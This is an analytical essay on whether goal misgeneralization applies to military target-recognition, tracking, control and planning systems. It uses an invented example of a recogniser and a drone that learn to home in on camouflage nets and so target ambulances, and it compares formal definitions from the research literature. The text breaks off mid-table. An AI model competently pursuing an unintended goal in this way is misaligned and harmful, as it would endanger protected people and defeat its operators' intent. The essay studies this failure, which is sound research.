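# Does goal misgeneralization apply to narrow military perception systems?

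## The question and the systems it is asked about

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system stays competent in a new setting but its behaviour serves a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations, using software agents that played simple video games. Military perception systems, by contrast, turn sensor data into labels, positions or tracks (this shape is a tank, it is here, it is moving north) and do not themselves choose what to do about them. Whether the concept applies to such systems is open to dispute.

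Suppose a target recogniser labels an ambulance as a missile launcher. This could be called a mistake, like a thermometer reading two degrees high. But if the recogniser makes the same mistake every time because it is very good at detecting a misleading feature, it can seem more accurate to say that it does a task well, though not the one its makers intended. The word "goal" is awkward here because it sounds odd to say that a thermometer has the wrong goal, and less odd to say so of a drone that flies around obstacles to reach the wrong vehicle. Yet the recogniser and the drone may have gone wrong in training in the same way.

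### From sensor to action

A recogniser is usually one part of a longer chain. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020), which presents a Lockheed Martin system, defines automatic target recognition as the detection and recognition of objects of interest in remotely sensed images, and traces it to the radar operators of the Second World War. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, divides the software's work into detecting something in the scene, classifying it, and then tracking it. Guidance then steers a vehicle or munition towards the tracked object. Planning determines what to look for, where and with what, and much of it happens before anyone switches on a sensor.

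| Stage | What it produces | Usually hand-written | Usually learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Regions of an image that may hold an object | The threshold for reporting a region; templates in older systems | The network that proposes regions |
| Classification | A label for each region | The list of permitted labels | The step from pixels to label |
| Tracking | An estimate of where the object is and will be | Equations of motion; rules for dropping a lost object | In some systems, a network that finds the object's outline |
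| Guidance | Steering commands | Control laws; limits on speed and height | In experimental aircraft, the manoeuvring itself |
| Planning | Tasks, routes and target lists | Orders, doctrine and rule-based software | More recently, language models that propose steps |

Real products mix the two columns. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a $50 to $100 module for small attack drones, consisting of a camera and a circuit board. The pilot finds a truck on the video feed and flips a switch. According to CSIS, one algorithm then tracks the truck while another handles the flying. A separate neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. At the expensive end, an AI pilot can fly the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, without help. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports tests of a hand-designed safety layer on that aircraft. The layer blends the pilot's commands with a backup controller's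 to keep the jet within limits. A human pilot flew those tests and at times pushed against the limits on purpose.

Humans still do most of the planning. An operator of Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone told CSIS that he receives a minute-by-minute plan of 15 to 20 pages before each mission. Language models are starting to be used for planning too. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) cite reported cases of their use in planning attacks, including a chatbot that a US start-up advertised for choosing munitions. They also point out that a weapon can select and attack targets without AI, by matching sensor readings to a pre-programmed target profile; some definitions of autonomous weapons include landmines.

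The split between hand-written and learned parts matters because goal misgeneralization is a failure in what training produced. A hand-written rule can be bad, but a person wrote it and an investigator can read it. ARI's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) draws the same contrast, saying that older weapon software caused tragic accidents but its logic could be understood afterward, whereas nobody can reliably predict how a trained system will behave outside the conditions of its training.

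### How the learned parts learn

In supervised learning, engineers give a model examples that each come with the correct output, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match. The Ukrainian acoustic network Zvook fits this pattern, with software that tells helicopters, cruise missiles and petrol-engined drones apart by sound. CSIS reports that when a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough data to train the model on it. The model's outputs don't affect which recording it receives next, so mistaking a helicopter for a missile during training doesn't change the next example.

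Reinforcement learning trains a system by reward, and each action affects what the system meets next. A bad turn, for example, puts a simulated fighter in a different part of the sky with a different opponent behind it. The European defence company Helsing trained its air-combat agent Centaur this way, as Osborne reports in *Helsing And Saab-Developed Artificial Intelligence Flies Gripen*. According to Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot*, the agent played against itself in simulators, and its training totalled more than 500,000 simulated flight hours. Saab (2025) announced that Centaur had controlled a Gripen E fighter in real flights, the first on 28 May 2025. The agent flew manoeuvres for combat beyond visual range and cued the pilot to fire.

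Supervised learning corresponds only loosely to perception, and reinforcement learning to action. CSIS lists reinforcement learning among the techniques in some Ukrainian target-recognition software, and language models typically learn first by predicting text and only afterwards from rewards based on human feedback. So a dispute about which systems can have wrong goals may be resolved differently from a dispute about training methods.

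Both kinds of training are exposed to distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. In a military example, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of object detectors trained on public, civilian image collections in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*. The test used 3,316 video frames from a military site in France and a test facility near Kongsberg in Norway, showing people, cars, T-72 tanks and armoured personnel carriers, sometimes behind trees or in snow. The best detector reached an average precision of 29.3 per cent, a measure that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. A predicted box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area covered by the two boxes.

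Further training on civilian drone footage raised one detector's score on aerial images from 17.5 to 27.1 but lowered its score on ground-level images from 26.9 to 18.9.

The 29.3 per cent reflects small and half-hidden targets as well as distribution shift, and the study included no detector trained on the military footage to help separate these effects. Some of the loss came from predicted boxes that left out a tank's gun barrel, which Liezenga and colleagues find unsurprising because the models had learned from images without tanks. The average score also combines scattered errors with consistent ones, and that distinction is needed to identify goal misgeneralization.

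### Failing without an end, and failing towards the wrong one

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) informally distinguishes capability failure, in which a system in a new setting fails to advance any goal competently, from goal misgeneralization, in which it competently advances a goal nobody intended.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both kinds of failure in one agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order in a simulated landscape, where it could often follow an expert bot making the same tour. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot. When they left its view alone and replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the new bot past every obstacle and kept collecting penalties,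 although it could observe them. Training had rewarded the agent only for correct visits, not for following. Following was a proxy, something that coincides with the intended outcome in training but diverges from it later.

The agent that skilfully followed the wrong bot ended with a reward far below zero. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually does better in this environment, ending with 0 or 1.

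Outside such experiments, it is harder to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that the wrong goal may itself lead to incompetent behaviour, and an observer then has trouble telling which failure came first.

### Nets and launchers

Suppose an army trains a vehicle recogniser on thousands of aerial photographs in which every hostile missile launcher sits under camouflage netting and no other vehicle does. All the labels are correct. A model could score perfectly on these photographs by learning what a launcher looks like or by learning what netting looks like. Suppose also that netting is easier to learn, and that training produces the netting model.

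In the field, medical units have started to hide their ambulances under nets, while the enemy leaves its launchers uncovered. The recogniser consistently labels the ambulances as launchers and misses the real launchers, even in rain, at dusk and from any angle. This is a wrong-cue error, a systematic mistake that a classifier makes because it follows a proxy, in this case the nets.

The perfect match between nets and launchers is a simplification, but military perception systems do face deliberate deception. According to CSIS, both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks, false artillery positions and advanced camouflage, which confuse both recognition software and human operators. For this reason, Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their models on fresh battlefield data.

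The invented netting problem can turn up in four kinds of system.

The recogniser as described is a classifier, a model that assigns a label to an image or signal. It outputs only the label "launcher", perhaps with a confidence score. The effect on the ambulance depends on the system that uses the label. In an autonomous weapon, as Blanchard and Bruun observe, a false identification can lead directly to an attack, while in a decision-support system a person must first accept the label and act on it.

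Suppose the classifier is connected to a tracker, software that estimates a chosen object's current and future positions from one measurement to the next. The tracker follows the labelled ambulance behind a row of trees and keeps the aim on it when it comes out, just as it would for a launcher. The tracking code contains nothing about nets, so the netting affects the tracker only through the classifier's label.

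A controller, software that chooses actions moment by moment, can go wrong without any separate label. In this version, the army trains a drone's controller in a simulator by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each launcher it reaches. The simulated launchers all carry nets. In the field, the drone corrects for gusts and avoids power lines, but it flies to the ambulances instead of launchers.

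The last version of the invented example is a planning agent, which breaks an objective into many steps and acts or proposes actions. Its operators tell it in words to find launchers. Every successful search in its training ended at a net, so in the field it orders imagery of places where nets are likely, sends drones to check them and drafts a target list full of ambulances. An agent that pursues the right objective but relies on the faulty classifier for its information is a milder case, though it looks much the same from outside. The planning agent, by contrast, keeps building its search around nets even when other reports place bare launchers elsewhere.

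### Three positions

People can agree on every fact in the invented example and still disagree about what to call it.

On the broadest view, goal misgeneralization covers all four systems. Shah and colleagues define the term for any learning system and do not require the model to represent a goal internally. Their examples include an image classifier that learned to detect snow instead of wolves. The tracker fits least well because it learned nothing about nets, and it seems to qualify only if one counts it together with the classifier that feeds it.

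A narrower position is that goal misgeneralization can apply to the controller and the planning agent but not to the other two systems, because only a system that chooses actions can have a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues define the term for reinforcement learning. They grant that supervised models that rely on unreliable features show a similar problem, but they consider capability failures and goal failures difficult to separate in those models. It is not obvious that they had planning agents built on language models in mind either, so the narrower position extends their definition to those agents but not to supervised models.

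The answer may depend on how one describes the system. Shah and colleagues write only that such errors in image classification "can be viewed as" goal misgeneralization, which leaves room for other views. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* holds that the examples so far conclusively show only a behavioural or functional form of the failure. This leaves open whether anything inside the system corresponds to the goal an observer infers from its behaviour. Someone who tests the hypothetical classifier on its own sees a model that mislabels a picture, while someone who watches the finished weapon, from camera to impact, sees a machine that flies to nets, even though the classifier may be the same.

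## Two definitions of goal misgeneralization and what each says about classifiers

The two papers that established the term define it differently. Langosco and colleagues first used "objective robustness failure", then adopted "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues. The Langosco definition requires a reward and a series of actions, whereas the Shah definition requires only a function from inputs to outputs, which can map photographs to labels as well as game screens to moves.

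Under both definitions, goal misgeneralization can happen without any mistake in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that it can happen even when the designers have specified their goal perfectly. In the invented netting example, the army labelled every photograph correctly. The definitions differ on whether its recogniser learned anything that should be called a goal.

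### Agents, devices and low reward

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for an agent trained to maximise a reward R, the intended objective. It occurs if, after the environment changes, the agent earns little of R because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward R′, the behavioural objective.

"Appears to optimise" needs a test, and *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) had already proposed one. An observer watches what a system does and describes it in two ways, as a device, directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, and as an agent, by the end it optimises. The observer works out how probable the behaviour would be under each description, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent.

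Langosco and colleagues write τ for a trajectory, the record of what happened in one run. For any candidate reward R, p<sub>agt</sub>(τ | R) is the probability that something pursuing R would produce that trajectory, and η<sub>agt</sub>(R) is the weight that the observer gives to R before watching. Adding up over all candidate rewards gives the agent mixture:

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R)$$

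The device mixture has the same form, with fixed rules d in place of rewards:

$$p_{\rm dev}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d)$$

A policy is the rule by which a system picks its actions. It undergoes goal misgeneralization if, in the new environment, its reward is low and p<sub>agt</sub>(τ) is greater than p<sub>dev</sub>(τ) on average over its trajectories.

The device term is easy to compute, because one can run the rule d and measure how often it produces τ. The agent term requires an assumption about how a reward-seeker behaves. A common one is that a trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(R(τ)), so trajectories with higher reward are exponentially more likely. The same terms can also be used to rank the possible behavioural objectives, since the weight of each R after observing τ is proportional to p<sub>agt</sub>(τ | R) η<sub>agt</sub>(R).

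The researchers checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using four kinds of scripted path instead of training a system. The first takes the shortest route to a goal square that stays where it was in training. The second takes the shortest route to that same square after the goal has moved elsewhere, which imitates goal misgeneralization. The third imitates a system that has memorised a single route. It wanders at random for 50 steps unless it crosses the old route, which it then follows. The fourth takes the shortest route to the goal, wherever it is.

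Each candidate agent pursued one square, and every accessible square got equal weight. The candidate devices reacted only to the kind of cell in front of them and to their own last move. Both agents and devices could move at random, and the calculation averaged over the rate at which they did so. In the results, a smaller negative logarithm means a better explanation.

| Scripted path | −log p<sub>agt</sub> | −log p<sub>dev</sub> | Probability of being an agent |
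|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust success | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The formula correctly separates the misgeneralizing path from the incompetent one. But it also gives the robust path 0.9999, so only the low reward shows that the misgeneralizing path has the wrong goal.

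This is a modest test, because the researchers built the four paths to fit the categories. They concede that in larger environments a useful prior over objectives is hard to choose and the sums quickly become intractable. For the agents they trained on games (CoinRun, the mazes, the keys and chests), they proposed a plausible wrong objective and compared the behaviour with it, without calculating the mixtures.

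Consistent behaviour is not enough to count as an agent under this test. In the original grid experiments, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle so that it turned whenever it met a wall. The device mixture explained the path far better (20.09 against 45.55 on the same kind of scale), although an onlooker might say the triangle wants to avoid walls. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was still classified as an agent, because simple reactions are unlikely to lead to a balloon that is hard to reach.

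### Why Langosco and colleagues keep to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, Langosco and colleagues can distinguish two things a system might get right or wrong. Its capabilities roughly correspond to an understanding of how the environment works, and its goal to an understanding of the reward. For example, an agent can know how to get past an obstacle and still head for the wrong place.

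A classifier offers no such pair. Langosco and colleagues give the case of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model mislabels them. Researchers disagree about whether the model is malfunctioning or competently using real patterns that people do not notice. The mislabelled picture is the same either way, but a malfunction would be a failure of capability, whereas a model competently using a real pattern looks more like a system with the wrong goal.

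We can still make a classifier fit the formula by treating each photograph as a one-move game, with the label as the move. If we sort the invented netting recogniser's photographs only by whether they show a net and whether they show a launcher, there are four kinds of photograph and, with two possible labels for each, 16 possible labelling rules. Suppose the recogniser receives one photograph of each kind and, random slips aside, outputs "launcher" exactly when there is a net.

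An observer who spreads the device prior evenly over all 16 rules gets a device probability of 1/16 for this behaviour. If the observer considers only two rewards, one for labelling nets and one for labelling launchers, the agent probability is 1/2, and the recogniser counts as an agent with probability 8/9. But if the observer allows 16 rewards, one to match each rule, both mixtures give 1/16, and the probability of being an agent drops to 1/2. The recogniser then fails the definition, despite producing the same outputs, because the definition requires the agent mixture to be strictly larger.

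The conclusion about the gridworld also depends on priors, but it is harder to reverse. A reward for reaching one square determines the best move from every other square, so a short description predicts many moves. To reach the opposite conclusion, an observer would have to favour in advance the rare rules that happen to lead to one particular square from everywhere. In the one-move game, by contrast, the reward for a label and the rule that outputs the label contain the same information.

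Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence. They hold that every physical system can be described either way and that the resulting probability is subjective. They treat a thermostat as a borderline case, since "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. Another of their examples seems to favour calling classifiers agents. AlphaGo's policy network plays Go well by reacting to the board, without any search, yet "it wants to win" is a far simpler description of it than its long list of weights.

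The netting recogniser also has many weights and a simple description. But that description, "it detects nets", can be restated as the rule "if there is a net, output 'launcher'", which is as short as any description of a goal. Nobody knows a rule that short for choosing good moves from Go boards. By this test, the recogniser is therefore more like the thermostat than like AlphaGo.

At least one recent formal treatment also covers only agents. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) supposes two utility functions, the intended one and a rival, that have the same optimal policies in every training situation. In some new situation, every policy that is optimal for the rival does very badly by the intended function. An agent that is robustly capable of serving the rival will then perform well in training but misgeneralize in the new situation. Nets and launchers fit the training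 condition, because no training photograph distinguishes them. But the definition also requires an agent that serves a utility function, so it applies to a classifier only if the classifier is such an agent.

### Capability as what quick tuning brings out

Shah and colleagues avoid that question by starting from any learned function and a score that rates it on the training data. Two versions of the function may score equally well in training and differ afterwards. Which one training produces depends on the leanings built into the model and on chance, such as its random starting values. Their definition then has three parts:

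- A model is *capable* of a task in a given setting if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching the task from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording a prompt or training further on a small amount of data.
- A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it already does the corresponding task well in that setting, without any tuning. Shah and colleagues took this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a thing by treating it as a rational agent.
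- *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when, in the new setting, the model is capable of the intended task, its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal, and its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

A goal in this sense is only a task that the model performs well, so the definition does not require the model to represent the goal internally.

Unlike Langosco and colleagues, Shah and colleagues require that the model be capable of the intended task, because they would call an incapable model's failure a capability failure. They describe their account of capability as provisional, and one of their toy examples shows how much depends on it. A flight-booking assistant rates flights by three features: total cost, number of stops, and whether any flight is at night. It learns from the past choices of a customer, Alice, who likes cheap daytime flights and strongly prefers to fly non-stop.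 Her choices are also consistent with a preference for expensive night flights, and the assistant learns that preference instead.

Tuning the assistant here means changing three numbers, which is enough to make it book what Alice wants. It is therefore capable of doing so, and its mistake counts as goal misgeneralization. It is not capable of choosing the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it lacks the necessary feature. If Alice had wanted that trip, an equally consistent mistake would have been a capability failure.

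Shah and colleagues set three further conditions for choosing their examples. The model must behave well in training and badly in deployment without further training. It must have clear capabilities that it visibly keeps in deployment. It must also score near-optimally on some non-trivial task in deployment, so that an observer can attribute a goal to it.

An appendix to the paper applies this to image classifiers. In its main case, Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately trained a classifier on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow. The classifier labelled a picture "wolf" if it contained snow and "husky" otherwise. Shah and colleagues interpret this as a misgeneralized goal of detecting snow, and they interpret three other classifiers similarly: one that responded to rulers instead of tumours, one that responded to the hospital instead of pneumonia, and one that may have responded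 to smiles instead of criminality.

The appendix lists the same capability, "image feature detection", for all four classifiers. This is weak evidence that each could do its intended task, because a model can be good at detecting features and still have no useful feature for wolves, just as the flight assistant had none for daytime flights. The appendix reports no attempt to tune the wolf classifier to see whether it had such a feature.

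### The netting recogniser, clause by clause

| Clause | Applied to the invented recogniser | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low test reward (Langosco and colleagues) | It receives no reward, but accuracy can stand in for one. It labels ambulances as launchers and misses bare launchers. | Met, by analogy |
| Agent mixture larger than device mixture (Langosco and colleagues) | The answer changes with the list of rewards that the observer considers. | Undecided |
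| Behaviour not consistent with the intended goal (Shah and colleagues) | It does not find launchers. | Met |
| Behaviour consistent with another goal (Shah and colleagues) | It finds nets in rain, at dusk and from any angle. | Met |
| Capable of the intended task (Shah and colleagues) | This depends on whether quick tuning would make it find launchers. | Open until someone tries |

So the narrow definition does not firmly settle whether goal misgeneralization applies to the recogniser. Under the broad definition, it applies if a condition that engineers can test is met. Research on misleading cues in image classifiers suggests what they might find.

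The last layer of a classifier weighs the features that earlier layers extract. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, 2022) found that networks that seem to rely heavily on a misleading feature often learn the relevant features too, but give them too little weight in the last layer. Retraining only that layer, on a small set of images in which the background did not predict the object, corrected much of this. For large models trained on ImageNet, retraining took only minutes on a single graphics processor and reduced their reliance on background and texture. *Complexity Matters* (2024) attributes the improvement to a large drop in the weight on neurons that carry the misleading feature, relative to those that carry the real one.

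If the netting recogniser is like these networks, it already has features for the shape of a launcher, and training it on a small set of photographs of bare launchers and netted ambulances would make it use them. Its error would then count as goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definition.

*Freeze then Train* (2022) gives a less encouraging account of when networks learn the relevant features. According to its theory, they do so only when the noise that keeps those features from predicting the label exactly is much smaller than the corresponding noise in the misleading features. Otherwise, training can make a network's features worse, so retraining the last layer has few useful features to draw on.

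The invented example violates the condition about as badly as possible. In the training photographs, nets predict the label without exception, so they have no such noise. The launchers are partly hidden under the nets, so their shapes must be harder to recognise. If the theory applies to this kind of recogniser, quick tuning might well fail, and the same steady error would then count as a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' definition.

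Oddly, this means that two recognisers could give identical labels to every photograph an army has, yet only one would count as a case of goal misgeneralization, because only that one retained features for launchers in its earlier layers. The broad definition does not require a goal inside the model, but applying it in full still requires looking at the model's internals as well as its labels.

### Does every consistent error have a goal?

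A more basic objection to the broad definition is that its clause about "some other goal" rules nothing out. Any model that always gives the same output for the same input perfectly performs the task of producing exactly those outputs. Every such model is therefore consistent with some goal, and every consistent error fits some task.

The problem appears in Shah and colleagues' own example of a capability failure, the sphere-visiting agent with the upside-down view. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and was extremely good at staying there.

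The obvious reply is Shah and colleagues' condition that the task be non-trivial and the score near-optimal. They use this condition to choose examples and do not include it in the definition, but one can add it. Once a person has named a task, requiring a near-optimal score rules out some models. For example, a recogniser that followed nets only 70 per cent of the time would not qualify as a good net detector. But the requirement cannot exclude tasks that someone makes up to fit the model, because the model always gets full marks on those. Only the word "non-trivial" could exclude them, and Shah and colleagues do not define it.

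Reinforcement learning research suggests a way to test whether a system has learned the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) supplements the agent's score with two other checks, because a low score alone is not sufficient evidence of a wrong goal. It measures how well the agent does on a specified proxy goal that was not used in training, and whether the agent still behaves capably in levels where the proxy and the true goal agree. In a game of keys and chests, where a proxy was difficult to define, the researchers counted the keys the agent carried. The agent could reach at most three chests in the levels that distinguished the two goals, so an agent with more than three keys was probably collecting keys it had no use for.

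An army could do the same with the invented recogniser. It would name nets as the suspected cue, then collect photographs it had not used to form that suspicion, such as netted haystacks and launchers without nets. If the labels match the presence of nets almost every time, "find nets" is a real description of the recogniser's behaviour, because it is short and correctly predicts new cases. If another recogniser mislabels 40 photographs that have nothing visible in common, the only task description that fits its errors is a list of those photographs, which does not help predict further errors.

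The reply succeeds on this reading. A task is non-trivial if someone can state it briefly without looking up the model's answers and if it predicts what the model will do next. The upside-down agent is a borderline case because "stay near the top" is brief, but that description would fail if the agent got stuck elsewhere on other maps. Langosco and colleagues' prior over rewards offers similar protection because its total weight is fixed, so an observer who adds rewards tailored to the behaviour must take weight from the others. Both methods still require some judgement, and it remains hard to classify a pattern that a model uses reliably but that no person can put into words.

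The repaired definition is not empty, but saying that a classifier has the wrong goal adds little to saying that it follows the wrong cue. In CoinRun, an agent's skill at getting past obstacles is distinct from its destination, and the same skill could take it somewhere else. For the netting recogniser, detecting nets is both the surviving skill and the supposed goal. The same is true of the classifier that followed rulers, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* gives as a case of a wrong goal leading to incompetence.

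Victoria Krakovna, one of Shah's co-authors, has made a similar point. In an interview that the review quotes, she calls "goal misgeneralization" perhaps more of a shorthand, since the system may just be following a wrong heuristic. She was speaking of the current examples in general, so her caution covers game-playing agents too.

### High-level goals

Ngo and colleagues draw an informal distinction that falls between the two definitions. They don't use mixtures, but they require the unintended goal that the system advances to be "a high-level goal", so performing just any task well is not enough.

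They do not define exactly what makes a goal high-level. On a natural reading, it is an outcome, such as having a large number of keys, that a system can bring about through many different actions. The hypothetical drone that flies around power lines to reach nets would then have a high-level goal, and so would the planning agent that keeps arranging searches for nets. The recogniser would not, because it only outputs a label.

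This reading excludes the recogniser because of what it does, not how it learned. That matters for systems that did not learn mainly from rewards. In an endnote, Ngo and colleagues leave open the possibility that goals arise in networks trained only by supervised or self-supervised learning (learning to predict parts of the training data). Their example is a language model that learned partly by imitating people who pursue goals. In that endnote, a system has goals if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to favoured outcomes, which is a stricter test than whether its behaviour advances a goal.

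Their practical reason for separating the two failures partly carries over to classifiers. They describe a policy that plans with one learned model of how the world changes and another of how much reward each state brings. A better world model would usually reduce capability failures, but if the reward model is biased, the same improvement can make matters worse because the policy plans more competently towards the wrong goal. In the netting example, a sharper camera would help a recogniser whose only trouble was blur, but it would also help the netting recogniser spot nets and so mislabel more ambulances. The recogniser can do this only with the photographs it receives, whereas a drone with the same fault could use the sharper picture to find its way to nets it would otherwise have missed.

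## Tests for whether a system has a goal

Both definitions of goal misgeneralization require a way to tell when a system has a goal. Langosco and colleagues compare agent descriptions with device descriptions, and Shah and colleagues count as a goal any task that a model already performs well. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed other tests, based on how a system learned, how well a goal predicts its behaviour, whether it would behave differently if its actions had different effects, or what happens inside it when it chooses.

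The tests have to separate goals from functions. Pumping blood is a heart's function, since a heart can pump well or badly and evolution preserved hearts because they pump, but few people would call a heart an agent that pursues the goal of circulation. A target recogniser can also do well or badly, and its makers built it for a purpose, but this shows only that it has a function. To count as having a goal, it would need some further property that a heart lacks.

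### Learning from what comes next

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of action. Under this theory, an output is an action if it comes from an internal state that correlates with some feature of the environment, and the system learned to produce the output in that state partly because of the correlation. Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. Pecking in that state brings palatable food, so the bird learns to peck at red pellets selectively.

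Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too broad. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, was trained by supervised learning to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Internal patterns that correlated with pandas came to cause the output "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets the conditions, although it does not seem to pursue anything.

Under Butlin's amendment, the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. Information about how outputs change the next inputs must influence the learning, and the learning must serve to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction.

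Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, meets this condition. The system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of this quantity:

$$R + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

Here R is the reward the system has just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action available there, and γ discounts later rewards. An action that earns no immediate reward can still get a high estimate if it leads to a state where a valuable action is possible. Over many attempts, credit for the final reward passes back along the chain of actions that led to it. The system may then learn to give up a small reward now for a larger one later.

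Nothing in AlexNet's training corresponds to s′, because the label the network gives doesn't affect which picture comes next. Butlin concludes that AlexNet has the function of classifying images but no goal. By the same reasoning, the invented netting recogniser has a function but no goal.

On Butlin's account, a trained feature has the function of producing whatever effect caused training to preserve it. Training preserved the netting recogniser's weights because they produced labels that matched people's labels, and people had labelled launchers "launcher". On this reading, the recogniser's function is to label launchers, and it malfunctions when it labels a netted ambulance as a launcher, as a heart does when it pumps too weakly. Its history arguably fits the function of labelling nets equally well, because nets and launchers always appeared together, but neither function gives it a goal.

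Because the test depends on a system's history, it can classify two systems differently even if they behave identically. Butlin considers a network trained by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement learning agent. The copy may choose the same action in every state, but it is not an agent, because its own training did not depend on what the actions led to. The original remains an agent even after engineers freeze its weights. A planning program that gets its model of the environment from a programmer also fails the test, because it has learned nothing. This last result is hard to accept, since it means that a program that works out a 50-step route to an objective lacks a goal merely because someone wrote its map by hand. Butlin's reason is that such planners have little autonomy.

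The history test also does not determine which goal a system has. In the invented example, the drone controller was trained by reinforcement learning, so it passes the test. Butlin explains an agent's actions by their contribution to reward, and the drone earned its reward by reaching launchers, all of which carried nets. Nothing in that history makes nets the goal. To find out whether the drone pursues nets, someone has to observe what it does when nets and launchers are in separate places.

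### Goals that predict behaviour

Dennett's intentional stance, on which Shah and colleagues also drew, can be applied without training records. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarises the three levels at which Dennett thinks we can understand a system. Using the physical stance, we predict a thermostat's behaviour from its circuits and metal parts. Using the design stance, we predict it from what the makers built the thermostat to do. Using the intentional stance, we predict it by treating the thermostat as believing that the room is cold and wanting it warmer. Dennett holds that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does.

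*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. Its simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of squares. Cheese is equally likely to be on the mouse's left or right, and the mouse can see where the cheese is and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The measure is how much better one can predict the mouse's moves by assuming that it wants cheese than by guessing at random.

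This requires a model of how an imperfect cheese-seeker behaves. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the model assumes nothing else about the mouse. With a single decision, this gives the probability of choosing d in situation s as

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]\right)}{\sum_{d'} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]\right)}$$

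where U is the utility, a numerical score for outcomes, and β expresses how reliably the mouse pursues it. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it almost always makes the better move. The goal-directedness of the mouse's actual policy π is the advantage over random guessing at whichever β predicts best. With n options, the formula is:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

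If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1, the best β for this mouse is the natural logarithm of 2. The average log-probability of its moves is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is 0.19 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

The measure can also identify a goal that differs from the reward. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues computed the best policies for a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge, widening the goal region from one square to four. The score for the environment's own reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because doing well at an easier task is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming at it. When they used a neural network to search for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed between about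 32 and 35. The policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal narrower than the reward described them better.

### Scoring the netting recogniser

Suppose that the invented netting recogniser outputs "launcher" for half of its photographs and "other vehicle" for the rest. Its label agrees with the presence of a net 98 per cent of the time, and the remaining 2 per cent are random slips. In the training photographs every launcher had a net and nothing else did, so the label also agreed with the presence of a launcher 98 per cent of the time. If a match is worth 1 and a mismatch −1, MacDermott and colleagues' formula gives

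$$0.693 + 0.98\ln 0.98 + 0.02\ln 0.02 \approx 0.595 \text{ nats}$$

for "launcher" and for "netting" alike. The training photographs therefore provide no reason to prefer one description to the other.

In the field, the two descriptions can diverge in different ways. Half of the photographs in each row of this table show launchers, and half show nets.

| Invented photographs | Agreement with "launcher" | Score for "launcher" | Agreement with "netting" | Score for "netting" |
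|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nets on launchers only | 98% | 0.595 | 98% | 0.595 |
| Mixed field: nets independent of launchers | 50% | 0 | 98% | 0.595 |
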